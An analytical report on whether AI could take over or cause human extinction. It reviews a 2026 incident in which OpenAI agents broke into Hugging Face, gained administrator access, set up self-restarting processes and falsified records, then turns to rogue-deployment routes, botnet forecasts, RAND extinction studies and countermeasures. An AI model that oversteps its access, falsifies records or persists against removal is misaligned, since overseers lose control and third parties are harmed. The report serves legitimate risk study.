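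OpenAI was therefore alert to misbehaving agents in June, in the sense this report uses, but it did not counter them effectively. Its staff had the authority and the means to stop the test but did not recognise how serious the problem was. OpenAI admits that the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would have gained a lot from this mistake without having to deceive anyone.

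Hugging Face was unaware for most of the attack. Its detection system, which uses an AI model to separate real threats from daily noise, flagged the intrusion, but too slowly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the delay to a failure to connect the separate signals, while Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* attributes it to a failure to pass the combined signal to the staff on call. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, 44% of which took place on Saturday 11 July. The agents' last action was on the Monday afternoon.

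This complicates the earlier calculation about a 100-step plan, which gave each step its own chance of exposing the whole plan. At Hugging Face, many steps left traces, but none of the traces meant much alone. A faster attacker leaves more traces in a given time, which should make it easier to detect, but it may also finish before anyone connects them.

### What ended the attack

Accounts differ about what stopped the agents. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, but could not discover why. Dwarkesh Patel takes this to mean that something at OpenAI ended the attack.

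Both explanations are probably partly right. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July, so the attack continued after many of the agents had stopped, but it was already shrinking when the defenders ended it. Nobody knows how they would have done against an attack on Saturday's scale, or against agents that kept trying to stay. Patel points out that the agents had set up self-restarting processes on 11 machines, so deleting the processes would not have been enough. Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines.

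According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also relied heavily on AI. Its AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked analysis of the attack code because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

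This partly supports Barak and Edelman's argument that people facing a capable AI would have capable AI too. Hugging Face had capable AI and it helped, but the safeguards on commercial models hindered the company's defense, while the attacking agents had theirs switched off. Hugging Face's AI also did much of its work in the investigation and clean-up, and did not keep the agents out.

The clean-up at OpenAI was incomplete. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They then gained control of a research cluster. RAND had warned that one AI model could build on another's partial success in this way. The agents did not try to avoid detection, and an alarm alerted OpenAI's security team the same day. In the first hours of 20 July, the team removed 22 administrator accounts that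 agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family. OpenAI controlled these systems and wanted the models off, but on 29 July, nine days after linking the attack to its own agents, it found one more version still in use.

For at least nine days after the attack began, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents these were. Schneier, a security expert, says that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A hostile AI that could make its attacks look like the work of a rival government might keep its opponents from joining forces against it. The July agents did not try this, but the delay in identifying them suggests that such a deception might work for a while.

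### Why the agents got so far

Some security experts do not think the attack reveals much about AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a major security failure "rather than an AI capability result". Horatau says OpenAI took a model trained to find and exploit flaws and ran it in an environment that nobody had designed to hold hostile code. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attack was new because of the attacker's speed and autonomy, not its techniques. Hugging Face judged that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. One of the biggest jumps in the agents' access came from an old configuration error that gave a shared account far too much authority.

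The agents also found several previously unknown flaws, some in the software meant to contain the agents. But the critics are right that the attack required ordinary skill, not superhuman insight. Hundreds of agents applied that skill at once through a weekend. This fits Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of AIs rather than their genius, better than the argument that a superintelligence would find strategies no human could imagine. Ordinary weaknesses are also widespread, and it is not very reassuring that an attack succeeded because of a bad configuration if most companies have one.

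OpenAI describes the two models involved as similar in scale, but it had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and that model carried out most of the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the break-ins, but Hugging Face's systems blocked their attempts to extend their access from there. This suggests that persistence and teamwork matter a great deal at a given level of general ability. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind took part, and because persistence depends partly on what a model is inclined to do.

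Karnofsky had assumed that a large population of AIs would coordinate, and the July agents did so without anyone arranging it. Some told others when to attack and when to wait, and the others mostly obeyed. Several agents gave up their remaining chances of passing the test to run experiments that would help the rest. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

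If none of 1,200 agents informed on the group, the chance that any one agent would inform is probably below about one in 400. Among the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation, a rate of one in 400 would still produce 750,000 informers. The July attack therefore shows that a conspiracy of about 1,000 agents can hold together for a few days, but it doesn't show whether a much larger one could last for years. All the agents ran on models from one company, which had trained at least one of those models to cooperate, so the attack is also little evidence about an alliance between AIs from rival companies.

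These findings also call for caution because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

### Cotra's route to takeover

Shortly after the investigation, Cotra wrote that, compared with similar incidents six months earlier, this one "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier incidents typically involved a single agent cheating on a test. Cotra's route to takeover goes through the AI company itself and depends on a rogue deployment, meaning a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. The table combines the steps Platformer quotes with those Cotra described in the interview.

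| Step | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate, without permission, on an aim nobody gave them | Yes, about 1,200 agents in July 2026 |
| Agents gain administrator access inside an AI company | Yes, to an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July |
| They start a lasting rogue deployment there | No |
| They disable or deceive the systems that would reveal it | In part: agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that investigators checked |
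| They draw each new model into the group, perhaps by tampering with its training | No, though agents on a later model used what earlier agents had left behind |
| The company hands its research over to the compromised systems, and the group gains control of future AI development | No |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the group seizes power | No |

Cotra thinks the best agents will probably be able to establish a rogue deployment by early 2027, within about six months of the investigation. It could start small, with perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents, and would then benefit as the company kept buying computers and training better models.

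This route avoids several of the objections to takeover stories. The agents would not need their own factories or power stations, at least at first, because people would supply what they needed. Nor would they need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. But the company would have to fail to notice for a long time, and keep handing over work after an incident as alarming as this one. If each of the five steps that nobody has fully observed had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 33%. More capable agents might raise the chance of every step at once, and if one attempt failed, the next generation of models might try again. However, one exposed attempt could lead people to check every other AI company for the same thing.

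The 50% figure is an impression, as the word "feels" indicates, and does not measure the chance of success. Cotra based it largely on the agents' inclinations, such as how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive they were. In the formula at the start of this report, those qualities mostly affect the chance that AI systems attempt something, not the chance that they succeed once people resist. The agents had advanced a long way towards making an attempt, but had faced only one weekend of weak resistance. The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. Gaining control of a research cluster may be much easier than gaining control of an army, so an attacker that had completed half the steps could still be far from succeeding.

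Patel argues that the public evidence does not rule out a hidden rogue deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, since the agents seem to have had the access and skill to create one. He doubts that it happened, because he would expect to see the consequences by now. Wijk and colleagues investigated only the period up to 13 July, so they cannot settle whether it did. Cotra thinks the agents lacked the permissions to launch more agents during that period.

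Critics reply that the safeguards were off and that the agents were only trying to pass a test. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a customer's chatbot, but stolen and downloadable models would not have that monitoring. AI companies also sometimes have to switch safeguards off to find out what their models can do.

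The agents only wanted to understand a scorer, so they had little reason to hide from people, keep control of Hugging Face or spread to other companies. The attack is a poor guide to how well they would have done at those things, and may understate their ability because they barely tried. Cotra told Patel that the agents hardly thought about humans at all. Cotra considers this the most comforting part of the story, but thinks it could easily have been different. The agents got their research plans from a paper that described an automatic scorer. If the paper had described human checkers, Cotra thinks they might have put the same effort into deceiving people, for instance by watching staff messages for signs of suspicion.

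Nobody can test this now because OpenAI has shut down the research model. Deceiving people who can investigate, compare notes and change the rules is also a different task from deceiving a program. Even after days of research, the agents never discovered that the scorer lacked the check they were trying to evade.

### Amodei's botnet forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worried in an essay that a swarm like the one in July could be capable, within 6 to 12 months, of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls together. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Franzen (2026) quotes the essay in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

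Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will come true. Security experts doubted it immediately. Sabin (2026) collected their replies in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* and noted that Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would work.

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called it nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of many separate networks running different technologies. A flaw in one company's routers doesn't affect another company's. This is a strong objection to the word "entire" but a weaker one to the estimate of damage. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, pointed out that agents could have a worldwide effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. He thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage.

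Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute described an AI swarm's need for costly computing as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run because the hijacked devices do the work. A swarm of AI agents needs powerful models and the hardware to run them. The provider of a commercial model can watch for the swarm and cut it off, and if the swarm uses a downloadable model instead, someone has to pay for the computers.

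A few thousand AI agents could write ordinary malicious software that spreads by itself, so a swarm would not need to run an AI model on every hijacked device. Researchers at the security company Calif have used AI to help build such a program, which could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. The agents could also steal computing power, as criminals already do.

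Even without those shortcuts, cost may be a fairly loose limit. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 to beat the Zero Energy range. At that rate, breaking into a million similar networks one at a time would cost $168 million, which is too much for a few escaped agents but little for a government. The real cost could be much higher, because well-defended networks would be harder to break into and some attempts would fail. Keeping control of the networks would add to the cost, since their owners would keep repairing them.

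Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. On one reading, Amodei's forecast would be correct if agents planted malicious software on a large share of the world's computers and people took months to remove it. That would be an economic disaster, but people would eventually get their computers back. A takeover in this report's sense would require the agents to keep the machines permanently, and greater hacking skill would help far less with that than with breaking in.

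### Other incidents involving AI agents

OpenAI's agents also used other people's computers without permission in incidents besides the July attack. In September 2026, researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier taken over a nearly abandoned wiki for German programmers. According to Franzen, the agents left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names and used the site to trade answers and techniques. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after it became public. Reuters reported that agents had used at least ten more websites in similar ways. It also reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a widely used library of software packages, in May, and that researchers had linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages.

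Much less is public about other developers. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic that works to keep models to their intended goals, referred to incidents Anthropic had encountered and urged colleagues to respond as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to them. He added that no AI company has a robust solution to the problem. Platformer reports that in a recent study of hacking tests, the AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. Patel also says that Claude Mythos was willing to try tampering with software supplies and manipulating people during the institute's tests.

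These cases are mostly evidence about what models attempt. They show that models from companies other than OpenAI also tend to break rules under pressure. They provide little evidence about whether an agent could keep going while people tried to stop it, because nobody tried to in the test cases and hardly anyone was watching the wiki.

### Hacking campaigns run by people

People have also used AI agents in deliberate attacks. These are closer to the pursuit of a hostile goal, because the attackers meant to do harm and get away with it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group linked to China had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

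A few months later, the company Gambit Security described a campaign in which one person used two AI systems against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an online reference page about the case, comments that an operation on this scale had previously required a team. If that is right, AI greatly increased what one person could do, but this is a judgement about a single case. Nobody ran the same campaign without AI for comparison, and the operator may have been unusually skilled.

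In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack outside a test (Fortune, 2026). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Sysdig named the attacking agent Jadepuffer, and soon found a new version that targeted trained AI models on company networks. These models are expensive to replace, and their owners may not have backups. In September, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several more cases in which criminals and government hackers had used swarms of agents. Some of the attackers started with Claude but switched to downloadable models after running into its safeguards. The safeguards may have slowed these attackers or left them with less skilled agents, but did not stop them.

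None of these sources gives a success rate usable in this report's formulas. Calculating one would require knowing how many targets the attackers tried, how well defended each one was and when the defenders noticed. The Chinese campaign comes closest, with about 30 targets and a few successes, but nobody has published what the group would have achieved with a weaker model, so the effect of capability is unknown.

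### The cases nobody has reported

The public record includes only incidents that someone detected and then chose or was forced to disclose. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that people know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack an outside company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI, the company could have kept the matter private. Even after the attack, no law required it to publish as much as it did.

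This bias makes the typical attack look more successful than it is, because attacks that fail early rarely make the news. It also makes agents look worse at hiding than they are, because attacks that succeed without anyone noticing are never recorded. Suppose agents carry out 50 clumsy attacks and 50 careful ones, and defenders notice 45 of the clumsy attacks but only 5 of the careful ones. Someone who studied the 50 known cases would conclude that nine out of ten attacks are clumsy, when only half are.

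The agents on the German wiki were careless. They wrote thousands of posts where anyone could read them, and outsiders still took months to find out. A more capable attacker would presumably be more careful, so the record of incidents may become less representative as AI improves.

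## Feasibility studies of human extinction

No AI incident has come close to killing everyone, so researchers studying whether an AI could do so have to reason about hypothetical cases. In May 2025 the policy institute RAND published the best-known attempt, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

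### Starting from the outcome

Michael Vermeer describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician worked out what an AI would need to cause human extinction, as distinct from the collapse of civilisation. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to refute it with three threats often called existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

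Failed scenarios cannot prove this hypothesis, though one convincing scenario would refute it. The RAND team analysed scenarios and did not have people play attackers and defenders, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls the study a set of war games. The study is therefore more informative about the physical size of the task than about how well people would resist.

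### Nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The team supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. These would still be too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, because the world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland and pasture, or roughly 4,000 for each warhead. Burning cities would also darken the sky and ruin harvests, but Vermeer expects less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs produced, even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn. The Sociable quotes the team as saying they "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

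*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports a less reassuring assessment from a commission of health experts for the medical journal The Lancet. In October 2026, the commission gave "extinction potential" before 2100 to both nuclear war followed by famine and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. It thought both had a low probability. Its view of nuclear war is closer to RAND's than it sounds, since RAND's team also expected a cataclysm but thought some people would probably survive.

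Pathogens worried the RAND team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995%. The team thought that designed pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but if 1% of humanity avoided infection, about 80 million people would survive. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely route to extinction, and did not rule it out.

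The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also quotes the team as saying that they could not see what AI would contribute. Any organisation attempting this would need the same enormous factories and would have to hide their purpose.

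### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.

An AI's objective determines whether it would try to cause human extinction, but its chance of success depends on whether it can deceive people, break into physical systems and operate without people. Greater intelligence would help most directly with deception. It might also help an AI break into physical systems, though owners can keep some of those off any network. Operating without people depends mainly on robots, power stations and spare parts, which somebody has to build first.

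An AI that killed most people quickly might stop working before it reached the last survivors. Power stations and data centres need staff, and the team thought the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down as people died. Greenhouse gases are a partial exception because they would go on heating the planet without further action, so The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario doesn't include the AI being able to survive without human maintainers.

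Each of these plans also has a slow stage. For the gases, it is the production and storage before the attack, while for a pathogen it comes afterwards, when the survivors know about the attack and are trying to stop it. Suppose that producing the gases takes ten years and that people have a 2% chance of discovering the plan in any given month. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98^120, or about 9%. If the AI could finish in five years, the chance would rise to about 30%. In this calculation, halving the production time helps the AI about as much as halving the monthly chance of discovery, but the speed of construction limits how much time it can save.

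Scientists have detected signs of secret gas production on a much smaller scale. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because someone was making it illegally. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The increase took several years to notice, but a few hundred million tonnes is more than 10,000 times that annual amount. An AI that stored the gas would leave less evidence in the air, but it would still have to buy raw materials and run factories on a scale that would be hard to hide.

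### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argues that the RAND team tested the wrong sequence of events. It says that those who take power by force seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and only need to convince people that resistance is hopeless. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

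An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction by any method and at any speed. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons for a made-up reason. In a comment below the article, its author cites past genocides as evidence that whoever already controls a population can easily kill it, even with simple technology.

Rotterdam is a poor measure of what a takeover would require of the attacker. A German army was already in the country, and more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died fighting it. The Dutch also expected to live under German rule, whereas people who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have no reason to surrender, so the AI would have to conceal that aim until it was in control. The Dutch government escaped to London and kept fighting until Allied armies liberated the country in 1945. To take over the world, an AI would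 have to defeat the equivalent of those Allies too, though if it did, nobody would be left to liberate the people it had conquered.

Another commenter objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, given that RAND had chosen to study methods of killing, and that control does not make a nuclear weapon more powerful. That is true, but control would remove most of the obstacles that the RAND team found.

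| What the AI needs | Without taking control first | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons or factories | Has to break in or trick people | Already controls them |
| Secrecy | Needed until people can no longer stop it | Needed only to avoid a revolt |
| Maintenance | Must manage alone once society collapses | Can keep human workers until robots replace them |
| Isolated survivors | Must reach them before its own systems fail | Can take decades to find them |

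The physical findings survive the objection. The world still has too few warheads to kill everyone directly, and a disease still has to reach its victims. But RAND's conclusion that extinction would be very hard holds only for an AI that tries to kill everyone before it has control. For an AI that attempts extinction, the overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{direct}) + P(\text{takeover}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{takeover})$$

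where "direct" means without a takeover first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct route has a 0.1% chance of success, that a takeover has a 10% chance, and that half of takeovers lead to extinction. The total is 5.1%. If the direct route turned out to be ten times harder, the total would fall only to 5.01%. The RAND study is about the smallest number in this sum. The Observatory, for its part, explains why a takeover would be enough but gives little evidence that an AI could achieve one. It suggests that an AI could manipulate what people believe through the media, or steal money and hire them, and it concedes that all of this is speculative.

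Takeover is also harder than extinction in some ways. An attacker that only wants everyone dead doesn't need to be obeyed or to survive its own attack. An AI that wants to rule has to keep its computers running and put down every rebellion for as long as it rules. A study showing that takeover was nearly impossible would therefore not rule out extinction.

People could still be in danger even if an attack failed at both. An attack that killed 99% of humanity would fail RAND's test and still be the worst event in human history. The RAND team warned that the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody.

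### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than itself. This is the same argument as the one about Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, and it has some force here. Three people who set out to examine familiar threats found one route, the gases, that might refute their hypothesis, so a longer search by a better team could well find others.

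Some risks are also hard to include because they are new. The Lancet commission considered "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which immune systems might not recognise. Dockrill reports that the commission left it out because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Excluding such risks is sensible when estimating the burden of disease, but not when deciding what is impossible. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on possible causes, finds deep uncertainty and serious methodological problems throughout the field.

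However, part of RAND's reasoning applies even to weapons that nobody has invented, because it depends on how numerous, adaptable and dispersed people are. Any method would have to reach remote islands, submarines and polar research stations, or make the whole planet uninhabitable, and it would have to keep working while people tried to adapt. A future study could build on this by starting from the ways people die, such as starvation, heat, poison and disease, and asking how much of each it would take to reach everyone. That list could be nearly complete, which a list of weapons never will be because new ones can always be invented.

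This still wouldn't rule out an unknown method, but it would show what such a method would have to accomplish. As it stands, the RAND study offers little evidence against the view that a superintelligence could invent self-replicating machines that spread across the world. The reasons to doubt that view come from the limits on experiments and simulation, which the study was not designed to test.

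### AI progress since the study

AI has advanced a great deal since May 2025, but not equally on everything the RAND team said an AI would need. Any attacker would still need the same tonnage of gas and the same number of warheads. Access to physical systems has probably become easier. Claude Mythos Preview has broken into simulated networks, including Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, although nobody was defending it. There is less evidence that AI has become better at hiding, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face barely tried to hide.

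The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but it did so before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), systems would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting being shut down. Most of these abilities correspond to RAND's requirements for access and deception.

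None of these advances lets an AI run power stations or repair its own hardware after people are gone. The Observatory thinks that generally capable robots may not be far off and that an AI could hire people to do physical work in the meantime. Those workers could help the AI prepare an attack, but they could not maintain its hardware if the attack killed them. The need to operate without people is therefore probably the requirement that has changed least, and it remains the best reason to doubt that an AI could cause extinction soon without taking control first.

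### Where resistance fails in AI 2027

Takeover scenarios also start from an outcome and its assumptions, but they usually follow a single path in detail. Pavel and colleagues built eight scenarios about AI and world politics using assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that those assumptions are failing. They chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews. They warn that the views of the AI experts they interviewed may have left blind spots. Such a scenario can show that a set of events is consistent, but the number of such scenarios is not evidence of how likely any of them is.

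AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more useful here because it has two endings. In the story, researchers at a fictional American company find worrying but inconclusive evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

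Resistance fails in the ending where the committee narrowly votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the government's trust. It secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and people build it a vast economy of robots. Only after that, in 2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By then it meets all of RAND's requirements, mostly because people supplied what it lacked. The Observatory says RAND should have tested this sequence.

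In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from one another, confirm that it has been deceiving them and shut it down. Agent-4 is equally capable in both endings up to the vote, so whether the takeover succeeds depends on whether people who are already suspicious act against it. The takeover ending depends most on the assumption that fear of a rival would make people keep using a system they had good reason to distrust. It also assumes that nobody would get another good chance to stop the system, because its successor is much better at hiding.

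Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites AI 2027 as an example of a fast "rogue AI" event and contrasts it with a gradual loss of human influence. The story has elements of both. The AI deceives people throughout, but people willingly give it most of its power, and hardly anyone resists until it is too late to succeed.

Real events can test at least the first assumption. Like the fictional committee, OpenAI's staff carried on after the warning in June 2026, but they had misjudged how serious the problem was. The committee knows what it may be dealing with and carries on because it fears losing a race. OpenAI's decision to stop in July was also much easier than the committee's, because the evidence was plain and OpenAI could give up a research model without giving up its lead.

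## What a warned world could do

In AI 2027, the people at the fictional company can still shut Agent-4 down once they decide to. Whether people could shut down a real system would depend on how far it had spread by then and how much else they would have to switch off to remove it.

### Shutting down agents inside an AI company

A rogue deployment is probably easiest to remove while it is running on its developer's computers. The best evidence about that stage comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used AI and how quickly it was improving. METR then judged whether agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how hard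 it would be to remove.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running once the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The agents' mix of abilities helps explain this. They could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an attacker needs once people resist. METR also knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside an artificial test, so nobody had seen how well one would do if it tried hard to stay.

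These conclusions are expert judgements. METR did not test them by planting a rogue deployment and timing how long staff took to remove it. Any company could have withdrawn silently from the study, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought were poorly supported and not very relevant. But the companies could not veto the published report, and METR stands by it.

METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months. The events at OpenAI in July loosely fit that prediction, since the company needed more than a week to remove all of its misbehaving agents even though they were not trying to avoid removal. METR's finding also assumes that a company treats the shutdown as urgent, and OpenAI did not when its monitoring first flagged agents in June.

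METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no repeat covering all four companies seems to have appeared by early December. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only Anthropic and addresses a different question, how much AI is speeding up research there. The best estimate of whether agents could survive a determined shutdown is therefore almost nine months old, and models have improved greatly since.

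### Acting against an AI that has spread

Defenders would be in a much worse position if the AI had already copied itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) imagines such an AI, which can also run without human maintainers and threatens both the US government and people at large. Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

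| Option | What it would take | Likely effect on the AI | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | About 150 warheads to cover a tenth of the world's land | Highly uncertain | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Stopping internet routing | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the US, acting at once | Stops most traffic, unless the AI builds other routes | Severe disruption to finance, infrastructure, public safety and armed forces |
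| Switching off the internet's address book | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the US | Most look-ups fail after about a day, but the AI may not need them | Much the same |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries | Slows traffic but does not stop it | Much the same |
| Releasing AI programs to hunt the AI or use up its computing power | Tools that nobody has built yet | Unknown | People might lose control of the tools |

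Using the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion to disable the AI's computers looks like the worst option. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Large data centres may have similar protection, while the power grids that people depend on would be much more exposed. The explosion would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, people would have destroyed the computers and communications they needed to fight it.

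Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating, but would not remove it from machines it already controlled. People would have to hunt down those copies without using the internet. Vermeer points out that a clever AI could get around a shutdown of the domain name system, which translates names people can remember into the numbers computers use, by using the numbers directly.

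Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than other options, though the idea is highly speculative. A program that hunts the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from machines that people were trying to defend.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, and that governments should therefore put prevention first and plan joint responses in advance. This conclusion is reasonable for the hardest case but much less informative about an attempt that people catch earlier, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer notes that authorities who knew where the AI was running might well prefer a power cut to a nuclear explosion. For an AI that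 needs large numbers of specialised chips, local power cuts may be the most useful countermeasure, and they deserve their own study.

Greater capability would help an AI against some of these measures more than others. A more capable AI would be better at finding new routes through a damaged network and evading programs that hunted it, but it would still need electricity to run. It could prepare for power cuts by spreading to more places before anyone acted. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Once a copy has left the company, switching off the company's machines is no longer enough to stop the AI.

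### What officials did in RAND's exercises

Someone also has to order a countermeasure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which people played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin had hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. After the players discussed what to do, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

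Before the players learned this, they spent much of their time on who was to blame, because their response depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to get ahead of any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

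Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four exercises, players also wanted to shut down infected machines. But they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off, and many of the machines belonged to private companies. Fear of another attack made players more willing to take drastic steps. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

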